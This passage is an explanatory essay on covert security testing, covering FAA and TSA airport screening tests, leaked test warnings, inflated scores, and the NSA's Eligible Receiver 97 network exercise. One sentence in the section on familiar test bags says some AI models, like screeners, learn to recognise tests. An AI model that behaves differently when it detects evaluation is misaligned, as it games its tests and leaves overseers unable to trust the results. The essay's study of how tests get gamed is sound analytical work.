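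The move to plant-run exercises after 2028 is the more serious change. The NRC does not apply any of its three safeguards against conflicts of interest when it observes a plant-run exercise. Its transition plan is due by June 2028. Unless that plan replaces the safeguards, the company being tested will write the attack scenario, choose the attackers and supply the equipment that records who was shot.

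## Easy and hard test items in airport screening

The score in a covert test at an airport checkpoint depends heavily on what the tester carries and how they pack it. A fake bomb lying flat on a folded shirt makes a clear shape on an X-ray screen, while the same bomb among cables, chargers and a hairdryer may be very hard to see. Before September 2001, the American government tested screeners both ways, but it could fine airlines only when screeners failed the easier tests.

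### A bomb in plain view

Airlines in the United States were then responsible for screening their own passengers, and most hired security companies to do it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checked the work by sending agents posing as passengers through checkpoints with guns and fake bombs.

Fixed rules required agents from the FAA's field offices to put a simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag and turn the bomb so that the X-ray operator could readily see it (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2002). The FAA also had a Red Team of four to eight people, formed after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. That team hid its simulated bombs in cluttered bags, as a terrorist probably would.

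The field offices' rules were easy because the results could lead to fines. For a fine to be legally valid, the test had to follow standard criteria that the screening companies knew beforehand. The Red Team's methods went beyond those criteria, so the FAA decided that it could not impose fines based on the team's findings. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), an airline could be fined up to $11,000 for missing a standard object such as a gun. The FAA imposed no fine for missing its more sophisticated fake bombs because it regarded them as training aids.

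This was fair to the companies, but it gave them a financial reason to prepare for only the easy items. Their screeners had little experience. Staff turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126% a year, and screeners could often earn more at the airport's fast-food restaurants. A company that was constantly training new people on a small budget would probably start by teaching them to spot the objects that could get its client fined.

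However, a standard test does not have to be easy. The FAA could have assembled a set of cluttered bags, told the companies what kind of clutter to expect and fined airlines when screeners missed the bomb. Airlines might have complained that some bags were harder than others, but the FAA could have measured each bag's difficulty by trying it on many screeners.

The FAA was already developing software called threat image projection that could help. It adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reacts. In early versions, the pictures appeared at set intervals, so screeners could predict them. Some appeared when there was no bag in the machine, and others were larger than the bag. Engineers had largely solved these problems by 2002, but the inspector general still wanted more realistic pictures, such as weapons partly hidden by clutter.

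### What the published rates measured

In FAA tests, screeners missed 13% of standard objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. These objects were the easier test items. The FAA and the airlines had already called the 1978 rate "significant and alarming".

There are no public figures for the harder items. Two weeks after the September 2001 attacks, Gerald Dillingham testified to Congress for GAO in *Vulnerabilities in, and Alternatives for, Preboard Screening Security Operations*. He said that detection had kept falling between 1991 and 1999, and that it fell "significantly" as the tests came closer to what a terrorist might do. He gave no numbers because the FAA had treated its test results as sensitive since 1997.

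GAO reported that in 1998 the FAA and a foreign government tested screeners in both countries with the same objects and procedures, and the foreign screeners found more than twice as large a share of the objects. Since the foreign screeners could not have found more than 100%, the American screeners must have found less than half. In 1987 American screeners had found 80% of the standard objects. Either they had become much worse by 1998 or the objects in the joint test were harder to find, or both. The comparison between the two countries is more reliable than the one between the two years, because everyone in the joint test looked for the same objects. But GAO did not publish the number of tests, and they may have covered only one airport in each country.

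Counts of real seizures can't replace these tests. Screeners found 2,853 guns in 1990 and 1,570 in 1999, but nobody knows whether fewer passengers carried guns or screeners missed more of them.

Changing the mix of test items can also make detection appear to improve. The FAA reported that in fiscal 1999 it had almost met its goal for detecting dangerous objects in carry-on bags. Its score combined the results for standard objects and fake bombs. GAO found that detection of both had fallen since the previous year, and that the combined score rose because agents had run proportionally more of the easy tests.

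The real detection rates are secret, but invented ones can show how the mix of test items affects the combined score. Suppose that in the first year agents run 500 tests with standard objects and 500 with fake bombs. Screeners find 80% of the standard objects and 40% of the bombs, for a combined score of 60%. The next year they find only 76% of the standard objects and 35% of the bombs, but the combined score rises to 68% because agents run 800 tests with standard objects and 200 with fake bombs.

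FAA officials told GAO that agents chose their own test objects and that nobody in charge had known the mix would change. That is plausible, but the score would have been just as misleading if they had known. GAO recommended separate goals for easy and hard items. The FAA refused because the Transportation Department was trying to limit its number of goals, which was a poor reason to keep a measure that could rise while screening got worse.

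### Bogdan Dzakovic's allegations

Bogdan Dzakovic joined the Red Team in 1995 after eight years as an air marshal. After the September 2001 attacks, he alleged that FAA managers had suppressed the team's results and stopped the team from returning to airports that did badly. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, referred his complaint to the Transportation Department in February 2002. The department's inspector general reported in August that investigators had found no evidence of a cover-up.

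Dzakovic's most detailed charge concerned a test at San Juan, Puerto Rico, in April 1998. A colleague, Carrie Hancasky, checked a bag in Miami for a flight to Barbados, got off during the stop in San Juan and did not return. The airline should have noticed that she was missing and removed her bag. Its computer system was down. Dzakovic said that an airline manager told Hancasky, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security." He also said that Leo Boivin, who ran the Red Team, ordered him to leave the remark out of his report.

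The report omits the remark, but Hancasky did not remember hearing it and Boivin denied giving the order. The local FAA office concluded that her bag had never left Miami, though it reprimanded the airline for failing to follow the manual procedure. Dzakovic also said that Boivin told him not to go back to San Juan. The Red Team tested there again in each of the next three years, which makes a lasting ban unlikely.

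His second charge was that Boivin made the team contact local FAA staff before testing the CTX, a machine that scans checked bags for explosives. Boivin said he only wanted to avoid paying for trips to machines that were broken or had no qualified operator, and that he withheld the exact dates. The calls did not lower failure rates, which were slightly higher afterward, but they did limit the tests to machines that were running. Until September 2001, airlines were required to use a CTX only when it was working and staffed, so on other days a bomber would not have had to get past it.

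Dzakovic also accused Tony Fainberg, the head of the FAA's security policy office, of tampering with a study of threat image projection in Reno, Nevada. The study took the five best and five worst screeners at spotting projected weapons and compared their scores with how well they found physical ones. According to Dzakovic, one screener did badly on the pictures but exceptionally well with physical objects, and Fainberg told him to exclude her.

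Fainberg denied it, and the Red Team member who led the tests knew of no exclusion. Fainberg also argued that one unusual screener would have made no appreciable difference, which is hard to accept in a study of ten people. The inspector general did fault the study for using picture scores that the screening company had collected well before the physical tests. An FAA evaluation in 2000 provided better evidence that the software was useful, but the inspector general still did not regard the software as a substitute for covert tests with physical objects.

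Dzakovic was right about the larger problem, which was that the Red Team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence and screening had never improved for long. At Frankfurt in 1996, screeners failed every test. The FAA's regional manager said that his inspectors had then worked with the airlines to correct the faults and that he had pressed German officials for better security, but nobody told the Red Team. Its members understandably suspected that managers were suppressing their findings.

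FAA headquarters sent summaries of the team's findings to the field offices, whose inspectors dealt with the airports every day. But when headquarters ordered an airline to fix a problem, it usually didn't send the field office its letter or the airline's reply, so the local inspectors did not know what the airline had promised to fix. Headquarters did not track the corrections either. The FAA did impose some fines in response to the team's work, presumably after field offices had confirmed the problems under the standard rules.

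The Red Team stood down after the September 2001 attacks, and the inspector general's staff took over covert testing for a time. They also found an "alarmingly high incidence" of failures. Congress moved screening from the airlines to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

### Sixty-seven failures in seventy

The best-known result of the TSA era comes from a leak. In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News that TSA screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. In one test, an undercover agent set off a metal detector, and the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

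TSA officials had argued for years that such tests were too hard. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the agency, told Congress that its own testers were like "super terrorists" because they knew the screening procedures exactly and could hide things in ways that even the best terrorists could not. This is a reasonable objection to using such a test as a measurement, since the failure rate will overstate the danger if the item is harder to find than anything an attacker could make.

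The objection is much weaker for the 2015 tests. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran them, told Congress in *TSA* (2015) that the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". They tested eight airports of different sizes, some of which used private screeners, and the results were the same everywhere. Roth's account is more reliable than ABC's, which described specialist red teams at dozens of airports, because his office ran the tests. He blamed the technology and the procedures as well as human error, and said some layers of security were "simply missing".

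Still, an auditor without training may carry a fake bomb that an expert built. Roth's office had also been testing airports for years and may have known which weaknesses to try. The public cannot judge how hard the tests were, because the full report is classified. Roth thought the secrecy was justified, and he did not give the failure rate in public.

The leak therefore doesn't reveal what the testers carried, where they hid it, or whether screeners missed some kinds of item more often than others. Roth (2016) explained in *Frustrated Travelers* that the audit was designed to evaluate the body scanners' software, which marks possible threats on an outline of a person, and how well screeners dealt with those threats. So many of the 70 tests probably involved something hidden on the body. The screeners' three successes in 70 tests are too few to blame on bad luck, but they do not show that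 screeners would miss 96% of the guns in carry-on bags.

In other rounds, the inspector general also reported significant weaknesses in body scanners in 2011, in access to secure areas in 2012 and in checked baggage in 2014. The TSA had spent more than $550 million on screening checked bags since an audit in 2009, but the results had not improved. After the next round of checkpoint tests, in 2017, Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* reported weaknesses in both the equipment and the screeners' work. International Airport Review reported that the TSA accepted those findings. It also quoted a reminder to members of Congress that their briefing had to stay classified.

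Without the rates, outsiders cannot tell whether screeners did better in 2017 than in 2015. Even someone with both rates would need to know whether the auditors used equally difficult items in both years.

### Repairing what the tests found

When a TSA screener fails a covert test, the law bars them from that task until they have had more training. Retraining makes sense if the screener was careless or forgot the procedure, but it achieves nothing if the scanner can't detect the item, so the agency has to find out the cause of each failure.

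For years, the TSA's Office of Inspection, which ran the agency's national tests, did not systematically record the causes of failures, according to GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008). Officials said they left out equipment failures because the fake bomb might have been badly made, in which case the machine was right not to sound an alarm. This can happen because a fake bomb has to resemble a real one to a machine as well as to a person. But the testers could have checked their fakes in a laboratory first. Without that check, they could not tell whether the fake or the scanner was at fault.

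The office later improved its methods. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), specialists now built the test items and hid them the same way each time. In fiscal 2016 the office ran one scenario 280 times at larger airports, using certain kinds of assembled bomb in carry-on bags. Results from tests like these are much easier to compare than the FAA's old combined score.

A second TSA office tested whether screeners followed procedures, and chose its test scenarios mainly by professional judgement. The agency's own risk assessment for 2016 listed 20 attacks through the lanes where trusted travellers get lighter screening, but only one of the office's 30 scenarios for fiscal 2017 used those lanes. The office's checkpoint scenarios also did not reflect the threats in the assessment. The tests could show whether staff followed procedures, but they were a poor guide to whether the checkpoint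 would stop the attacks that worried the agency most.

Repairs were slow even after good tests. After the 2015 round, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson summoned the TSA's leaders within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results, and the agency drew up a list of 22 major corrective actions. In June 2016, 21 of the 22 were still open. Roth was nonetheless satisfied with the effort, and some of the work was bound to take more than a year.

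In 2015 the TSA also set up a process for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole system. Its inspectors submitted nine weaknesses, and by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

Faster improvement is possible, even within months. In 1998 and 1999, staff of the Transportation Department's inspector general got into secure areas in 68% of their attempts at eight major airports. They reported the results, and when they tested again between December 1999 and March 2000, the rate had fallen to somewhat more than 30%, according to Dillingham, which was still poor.

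### A finding that thirteen people could read

In 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the rule that most passengers had to take off their shoes at checkpoints. The department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, was running covert tests that year. On 26 August he sent Noem a "Seven-Day Letter", a warning reserved for urgent problems. According to an account quoted in a statement from Senator Tammy Duckworth, carried by Capitol Releases, the finding was that the body scanners "can't scan shoes" and that the new policy had accidentally created a weakness.

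CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on Cuffari's letters, reports that on 18 September the department restricted a key finding, classified as Top Secret, to 13 people Noem had chosen: three members of Congress, two of Cuffari's staff, seven department employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. Nobody in the TSA's leadership was on the list, and sharing the finding with anyone else required Noem's written permission.

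Such a finding is worth protecting, because terrorists could use a reliable way of getting a bomb past a body scanner, and somebody had leaked the 2015 results before the final report was finished. But the inspector general's 2015 report was also classified, and the TSA had still received its findings and begun making changes. This time the restriction kept the details from the officials who write the screening procedures, choose the scanners and train the screeners, so they could not tell screeners to check for the weakness. The secrecy could delay an attack, but the weakness would remain, and a terrorist could still discover it by experimenting.

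Noem also had a stake in the finding, because it cast doubt on her own policy. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, federal law lets the Secretary limit the office's access to records, or end a project, to prevent the disclosure of classified information. Noem let the audit finish but controlled who could read its most important result.

Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November 2025. The department had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do. His office wrote in December, February and March asking for a response, and asked Noem to lift the restriction so it could discuss the finding with the TSA. By late March 2026, when CBS News published its account, the TSA had not formally responded, and Markwayne Mullin had just replaced Noem.

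Noem had told Congress under oath that the department had carried out all the recommendations. Cuffari wrote on 4 March that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this. Spokespeople for the department and the TSA called the report misleading and said they had taken every recommended step, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. One of the seven department employees on the list could have told the TSA to make a useful change to a procedure without explaining why, but the auditors had no way to check.

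The spokespeople also cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the new shoe policy had not made airports less safe. Those tests are relevant to Cuffari's concern only if the testers hid similar items in their shoes. Without access to the finding, the TSA's leaders would have struggled to know which items to use.

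## Advance warning and familiar testers

A covert test measures everyday security only if the staff treat the tester like anyone else. But staff who face repeated tests have good reason to get better at the tests themselves. A TSA screener who fails one has to stop doing that task and retrain, and managers have to explain the airport's score. Somebody may leak the test, which breaks a rule but can begin as gossip. Staff may also come to recognise the tester, the tester's bag or the usual time of day, or training may narrow to little except what testers usually bring, and neither breaks a rule.

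Suppose screeners find 40% of hidden weapons on an ordinary day, but they recognise half of the tests and find every weapon in those. They also find 40% of the weapons in the other half, so they score 70%. If they learn to recognise three-quarters of the tests, their score rises to 85%, although a terrorist is as likely to get through as before.

### Following the testers at San Francisco

Guards at Y-12 saw the attack plans the day before the exercise. Screeners at San Francisco International Airport got their information minutes before they needed it. A private company, Covenant Aviation Security, did the screening there under TSA supervision, as part of a trial of private screeners at five airports. On 6 February 2003, a security breach emptied the largest terminal and disrupted more than 40 flights, at an estimated cost of $800,000. Later that month, journalists ran unauthorised tests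 at the checkpoints.

According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), the TSA's deputy director at the airport had the control room tell checkpoint supervisors whenever covert testing began. Managers said they wanted the control room to react quickly to breaches, so they encouraged its staff to practise following testers from one camera to the next, which is a skill a control room needs. But from August 2003 to May 2004, when federal testers visited four times, the staff also tracked testers on foot and told the checkpoints, before the testers arrived, what they looked like and where they were.

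TSA managers denied ordering anyone to pass on descriptions and said that any employees who did so had acted on their own. Covenant's staff gave the inspector general evidence that a member of TSA management had given the order orally. The descriptions stopped when a Covenant employee in the control room refused to give them and urged the company to intervene. Until January 2005, supervisors still heard when testing had begun. After that, the TSA still informed the control room, but the control room could no longer tell the checkpoints.

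### Gossip at Jackson

In February 2004, screeners in Jackson, Mississippi, learned through a leak the gender and race of the TSA's undercover testers, the types of weapon they carried and where they had hidden the weapons in carry-on and checked bags. A TSA spokesman quoted in AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007) said that some Jackson screeners had been working temporarily at Hattiesburg and Meridian when the testers came through, and told their colleagues when they returned.

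In a report to the head of the TSA, quoted in the Picayune Item's *Report says Jackson TSA employees cheated on inspections* (2007), the inspector general wrote that his staff could not trace the source of the information "with absolute certainty", but that it had reached TSA staff at all levels at Jackson. The TSA's own inquiry had earlier found the allegations "without merit".

The agency then stopped scheduling tests of neighbouring airports for about the same time. That closes this route, but screeners who would repeat such a story can presumably also do so by telephone.

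Two proven cases among some 440 airports are not enough to show a national pattern. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International and Other Selected Airports* (2008) covered Jackson and five other airports, and said it was not suggesting that the problems were prevalent across the TSA.

### The e-mail of 28 April 2006

In the spring of 2006 the inspector general's auditors set out to test 14 airports, mainly their controls on access to restricted areas. Airlines and airport authorities run those controls, but the auditors also went through TSA checkpoints. At their third stop, Jacksonville, Florida, airport security workers noticed them and began to warn other airports.

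The TSA's director at Minneapolis–St Paul forwarded one of these warnings to NetHub, the office through which TSA headquarters sends messages to its airports. NetHub retitled it "NOTICE OF POSSIBLE SECURITY TEST" and sent it to about 388 users. The notice described two people with a stack of false identity cards who changed the date on a boarding pass to get through the checkpoint. One of them, a white woman, carried a card with an Asian woman's photograph. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) found that at least 187 people had received it anyway, including four at three airports that the auditors had not yet visited.

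Kip Hawley, who then led the TSA, told Congress that nobody had meant to tip off the screeners. He said the official who sent the message found its references to the Department of Transportation and the FAA suspicious, and worried that terrorists might be posing as government testers. His explanation is more plausible because the message named the wrong agencies. The auditors worked for Homeland Security, and the FAA no longer oversaw airport screening.

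The inspector general did not believe that TSA staff had feared impostors. He argued that if they had, they would have alerted the FBI, the air marshals or their own intelligence section, and they alerted none of these. The TSA also pointed out that airport police had spread the warning a day earlier and that there was no evidence the e-mail had affected any test. The inspector general replied that TSA officials had compromised his auditors' methods and interfered with his office's legitimate work. He was more cautious about the effect on the tests, writing that the disclosure had "potentially undermined" their integrity.

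Officials' conduct after the recall is harder to defend. Several senior officials, including the TSA's liaison to the auditors, knew about the e-mail, but none told the auditors. A telephone call would have let the team change its members or methods before visiting the other 11 airports. According to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test*, the TSA later introduced a high-level review of such messages.

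### Familiar faces and a familiar bag

Screeners can detect a covert test without advance warning if they recognise the tester. From 2007 the TSA ran a programme of about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which officials at each airport recruited people to carry the weapons and fake bombs. When GAO contacted ten airports, officials at seven said they had difficulty finding people the screeners would not recognise. One small airport relied on new employees, National Guard members and staff from the FAA and the FBI.

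Testers the screeners have never met can also give the test away. Zenko argues in *How Not to Red Team* that government employees may look or behave differently from ordinary travellers, and that testers who sympathise with the screeners may unconsciously help them. Zenko offers no measurements of this, but the argument is a reason to doubt that replacing one group of officials with another solves the problem.

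On later visits, GAO found that screeners had also come to recognise the test equipment. A screener at one airport said staff often knew a test was under way because officials hid the weapons in the same bag every time. At another, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. A screener who reacts to that bag has learned to recognise the test, as some AI models do, and may be no better at finding a bomb in any other bag.

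Projected threats are false weapons that software adds to X-ray images to keep screeners alert and to score them. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that some of the early ones appeared at set intervals, so a screener could concentrate when one was due and relax in between. The fixed timing defeated both purposes.

Engineers fixed the timing, but screeners could still learn the pictures. Screeners who identify too few pictures in a month have to retrain, which gives them a reason to memorise the collection. The TSA therefore replaces pictures that nearly everyone spots and checks whether those that many screeners miss are unrealistically hard. It has made these choices with incomplete results. In fiscal 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported none.

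### Training for the test

Training can distort a score even when the people being tested don't recognise the tester or the test. Before September 2001, the FAA could fine airlines only for failures on its easier, standard tests, so screening companies had a reason to train for little else. Screeners did worse as tests became more realistic. Narrow training would produce that pattern, but well-hidden bombs are also harder to find whatever the training, so these scores cannot show how much of the difference came from preparation.

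The TSA's annual certification exam is a clearer example of a score rising because the test changed. In 2015 the agency began letting screeners practice a practical task, such as a pat-down, up to twice before an examiner scored them. It also spread the exam over the year and moved the practical parts from a classroom to a realistic setting, such as an unused screening lane. The share of screeners who passed at the first attempt went up. TSA officials said the old exam had caused unnecessary anxiety, and they may be right, since nervous screeners can fail tasks they do well every day. But a higher pass rate after practice runs is not evidence that passengers were getting better pat-downs.

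Training for a test does no harm if the test covers the attacks that matter. If it covers only a few of them, training raises the score without changing how staff would handle the rest, so the score becomes misleading.

### Outside testers at 40 airports

The best measurement of these effects comes from the TSA. Its headquarters grew suspicious of the local testing programme because some airports scored much higher than others on the same tests. In fiscal 2015 it hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports, then compared the results with local testers' earlier ones. They differed at most of the airports. GAO reported that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and that the earlier pass rates had therefore probably overstated their performance.

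The comparison used the same airports, so the contractor cannot have done better just by choosing weaker ones. It also used the same type of test, which limits how much the testers' attempts could have differed. But the contractor's testers may have been better at hiding things, built more convincing fake bombs, or been stricter about what counted as a pass.

Scoring habits can affect results, and outside examiners do not always give lower scores than insiders. In 2010 the TSA stopped using an outside contractor to mark its certification exam and gave the work to its own staff. Pass rates fell, and officials said this was because the agency's examiners were less flexible than the contractor had been.

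The two sets of covert tests also took place at different times, but a decline in screening between them seems unlikely to explain much of the difference in results. The TSA was retraining all its screeners in 2015, after the inspector general's testers had got past them in 67 of 70 tests, and any benefit would have improved the screeners' results in the contractor's tests.

The TSA classified the scores, so the public does not know how large the gap was. The scores would allow a rough estimate of how often staff recognised the local testers. For example, if screeners caught 80% of the local tests and 50% of the contractor's, they must have recognised the testers in 60% of the local tests. This assumes that they always caught a tester they recognised, never recognised the contractor's people and faced equally difficult tests.

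When the contractor continued testing for another six months, the gap between its scores and the local ones shrank. Headquarters attributed this to better communication with local directors, who by then knew that somebody was checking their results. GAO does not report whether the local scores fell or the contractor's rose. Lower local scores would suggest more honest testing, while higher contractor scores could mean that screening had improved or that screeners had begun to recognise the contractor too.

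A second comparison removed the difference in timing. In late 2016 the TSA started sending teams from headquarters to repeat some of the scenarios that local teams were running in the same period. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal 2018. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught a smaller share of the headquarters tests than of the local ones, and the difference exceeded the limit in the TSA's own standard for reliable results. GAO staff who observed tests saw screeners pass every local one and fail many of the headquarters ones.

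For checked baggage, the two teams' results agreed closely enough to meet the standard. This is consistent with recognition causing the gap at the checkpoints, since the people who screen checked bags seldom see who packed them. But the results may also have agreed because a machine automatically searches checked bags for explosives, so the tester's skill and the screener's suspicions have less influence. The headquarters testers also had extra training, so recognition probably accounts for only part of the gap.

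Meanwhile, the TSA was using the local scores, which were higher, in its quarterly performance reports to the White House Office of Management and Budget. In October 2018 it told the office it was reviewing the quality of the figures and expected to have new measures by fiscal 2020.

### Notice without a date

In August 1999, by contrast, the manager of the FAA's Red Team ordered it to begin calling the agency's own security manager at an airport before testing a CTX, the scanner for checked bags. Several team members confirmed that the callers were not to give exact dates or times. All other Red Team tests remained unannounced.

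The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General compared the team's records from before and after the warning calls began. The failure rate was slightly higher afterward, though not appreciably different. It should have fallen if warnings always helped the defenders.

Bogdan Dzakovic, the team member who complained about the calls, said that he followed the order on two trips, saw a large discrepancy in the results and went back to arriving unannounced without asking anyone. The inspector general's overall figures do not support his account. But if he did stop calling, some of the tests recorded after August 1999 were unannounced, which would make the effect of the calls harder to see. The inspector general also published no rates or numbers of tests, so a small effect in either direction could be due to chance.

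Even so, these calls might have changed little. They went to an FAA official, who may not have told the airline or the machine's operator. An operator who did hear about a coming visit would not have known which bag to look for, or even which week to be careful.

Suppose testers plan to send ten bags through a machine that scans 2,000 a day. If the operator knows only that they will come sometime in the next 30 days, one bag in 6,000 is a test, and nobody can stay especially alert for that long. If the operator hears that testing starts this morning, one bag in 200 is a test. If the operator also has a description that fits only 20 of the day's bags, including all ten of the testers', half of the bags that fit it are tests. The warnings at San Francisco and Jackson were of this last kind.

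A warning without a date is more useful to defenders who can make lasting preparations. In the 1990s, nuclear plants that had up to a year's notice of a mock attack built fences and firing positions, which would have worked on any day. An airline with a few weeks' notice could repair a broken scanner or find a qualified operator, but it could not keep a tired operator alert for a month.

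## Eligible Receiver 97, a surprise test of Defense Department networks

In June 1997, a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, broke into Defense Department networks during an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The people who ran the department's computers had no warning. The team could use only tools that anyone could buy or download, and it still succeeded within days. The break-ins were real, but the exercise also became famous for attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines that nobody carried out.

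### A year of asking permission

The exercise was the idea of Lt. Gen. Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director. *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that Minihan had earlier led an Air Force centre whose technicians kept finding hackers in military computers, but few senior officers took notice. The Pentagon's Joint Staff held an exercise called Eligible Receiver every year, and Minihan wanted the next one to include a real attack.

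Getting permission for the exercise took a year. The Pentagon's general counsel doubted that anyone could legally hack into military computers, even for a test. The NSA's lawyers pointed to a 1990 presidential directive that allowed it with the written consent of the Secretary of Defense, and Secretary William Perry signed. The lawyers' one restriction was that the team could not use its top secret equipment.

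The red team then spent about three and a half months studying the networks and choosing targets. Hardly anyone else knew about the exercise, so when the NSA's security staff noticed that the agency's lawyer, Richard Marshall, was coming in at odd hours, they began investigating him for espionage. An official told one security officer the truth and instructed him to pretend that the investigation was continuing.

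The exercise was less secret once it began. A message from the Joint Staff (1997) activated a round-the-clock crisis team from 10 a.m. Washington time on 9 June, and its subject line named the exercise. The headquarters staff on that team, who formed the core of the blue team, therefore knew from the first day that they were in a drill, though the officers whose computers the red team was attacking apparently did not.

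### Real break-ins and imaginary blackouts

In the scenario, North Korea and Iran, later joined by Cuba, attacked the United States to make it change its policies towards them. They first attacked the power grids and 911 emergency lines of eight American cities and the island of Oahu. This part was a tabletop game, in which the players talk through events. A 1999 briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, calls it "simulated but based on assessed vulnerabilities". The imaginary hackers used knowledge from public sources to enter the power companies' systems through the computers that control equipment remotely.

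The red team carried out real attacks on military networks. Its targets included the Pacific Command, three other combatant commands, the Defense Logistics Agency and the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war. On most systems the red team only left a marker to prove that it had been there. On others it altered messages, sent false e-mails, deleted files and reformatted hard drives. Exercise controllers in the 2010s usually didn't let Pentagon red teams do that much.

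What happened in the third part, a campaign of physical attacks, is much less clear. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, describes declassified slides in which North Korean commandos hijack a ship, the *National Pride*, and attackers take four civilians hostage at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii. Martelle writes that role-players hijacked the ship at sea, but in his list of the documents he describes the same slides as "relating entirely fictional events". The 1999 briefing mentions only the attacks on infrastructure and military networks. Role-players may have boarded a ship, or the hijacking may have existed only on slides for the crisis team to discuss.

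### Four days in June

The planners had set aside two weeks for the exercise and could have extended it by another two. They ended it after four days because the red team had been so successful, according to *What Is a Cyber Warrior* (2021), a history of the American military's computer specialists.

Kaplan writes that the team got into the National Military Command Center on the first day. Many computers had no password, and others had passwords such as "12345". The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate gave the team the most trouble, until a team member phoned and said he was from the Pentagon's computer department and needed to reset everyone's password. The person who answered gave him the existing password.

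In a video about the results, Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said that the blue team was "on the run by the third day". According to the video, the break-ins significantly affected American forces' command and control, meaning commanders' ability to know what was happening and give orders. After many messages turned out to be false or went missing, one officer wrote to his commander, "I don't trust my command-control," in an e-mail that the red team also intercepted.

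Kaplan reports that only one person in the department responded effectively, a technical officer with a Marine unit in the Pacific who saw a server behaving oddly and disconnected it. The red team also came across people in the networks who had French internet addresses and were not part of the exercise.

Systems were still being restored weeks after the exercise, according to *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of Department of Defense slides from about the start of July. By then the NSA had handed over about 80% of its list of vulnerabilities and expected to hand over the rest by August.

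### What the restrictions add to the result

The defenders' failure is more worrying because the red team could not use secret tools, and the same is true of later Pentagon exercises that limited the red team. North Korea could have obtained the same software, guessed the same passwords and made the same telephone call, so nobody could dismiss the break-ins as something only the NSA could do.

Abernethy also said of the red team that "we only played about 30% of what we could have". The figure is his own rough estimate, and he might have meant tools, targets or planned attacks. It supports the view that a real attack could have gone further, but it cannot be used to calculate how much further.

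The red team had some advantages over a foreign attacker. Its members tested the security of new government equipment for a living and did not have to fear arrest or retaliation. NSA staff already working inside the Pentagon and at a Pacific Command site searched the rubbish for passwords, which North Korea would have needed a spy to do. These advantages probably account for some of the break-ins, but any attacker who could reach a computer without a password could have got into it.

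The exercise was a poorer test of how the government would make decisions in such a crisis. In *Observation Report*, Maj. Gen. Byron complained that the scripted events gave the Joint Staff's policy directorate nothing to do. When its officers tried to explain what a strategic attack by a foreign country would mean for policy, others dismissed this as irrelevant to the exercise. Only eight of its officers took part. The 1999 briefing nevertheless concluded that national decision-making was too slow for such attacks. That may well have been true, but the planners had left out many of the people who would have advised on those decisions.

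### Doubts about the power grid

George Smith argued in "An Electronic Pearl Harbor?" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, autumn 1998) that the Pentagon was frightening people with very little evidence. He ridiculed the exercise's attack on the 911 system. As he understood it, the planners assumed that a mass e-mail saying 911 had failed would make everyone who read it panic and dial 911, overloading the lines. He objected that television would be more likely than e-mail to carry news of a real failure, that internet users were used to hoaxes, and that many people who relied on 911 were not online.

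The claim about electricity was hard to check. John Hamre, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in July 1998 that "we didn't really let them take down the power system", but that the team had to prove it knew how. The Pentagon kept the proof secret. Smith had some reason to be suspicious, because he had looked into a widely quoted estimate of 250,000 intrusions into military computers in 1995. The department had received about 500 reports, assumed these were only 0.2% of intrusions, and multiplied by 500.

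Smith was right that the exercise did not show that hackers could black out a city. It recorded what the planners believed hackers could do, which may have been correct but was not something the exercise could test. Newspapers soon reported this belief as a demonstrated result. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, for example, reported that the red team had demonstrated it could interrupt electrical power and emergency telephone service in several cities.

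Smith's doubts are less persuasive about the military networks. He argued that outsiders would struggle to alter a military database convincingly without an insider's help. After months of preparation, the red team did change data and messages, although it isn't known how long any of the false information went unnoticed.

Outsiders still have to take much of the story on trust. The Pentagon withheld 13 of the 26 pages of its 1997 slides in full, and the rest are mostly headings and a list of follow-up tasks. The best stories come from Kaplan, who recounts private conversations that only the people involved could have described. Some of those people had an interest in a dramatic result. Minihan wanted more money for information warfare, and Brig. Gen. John Campbell, who presented the findings, later commanded the organisation that the Pentagon set up in response. Kaplan also writes that the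 red team penetrated the department's entire network, whereas the official 1999 briefing refers to "many computer systems".

However, the briefing independently supports the main points, including that the intrusions were real, the tools were commonly available and the defenders could detect little. Michael Sare, the Navy captain who led the red team, filed the request that got the slides and seven other documents released. He, Abernethy and Campbell have all pressed for the release of more records, which they would have little reason to do if the records contradicted them.

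### Solar Sunrise

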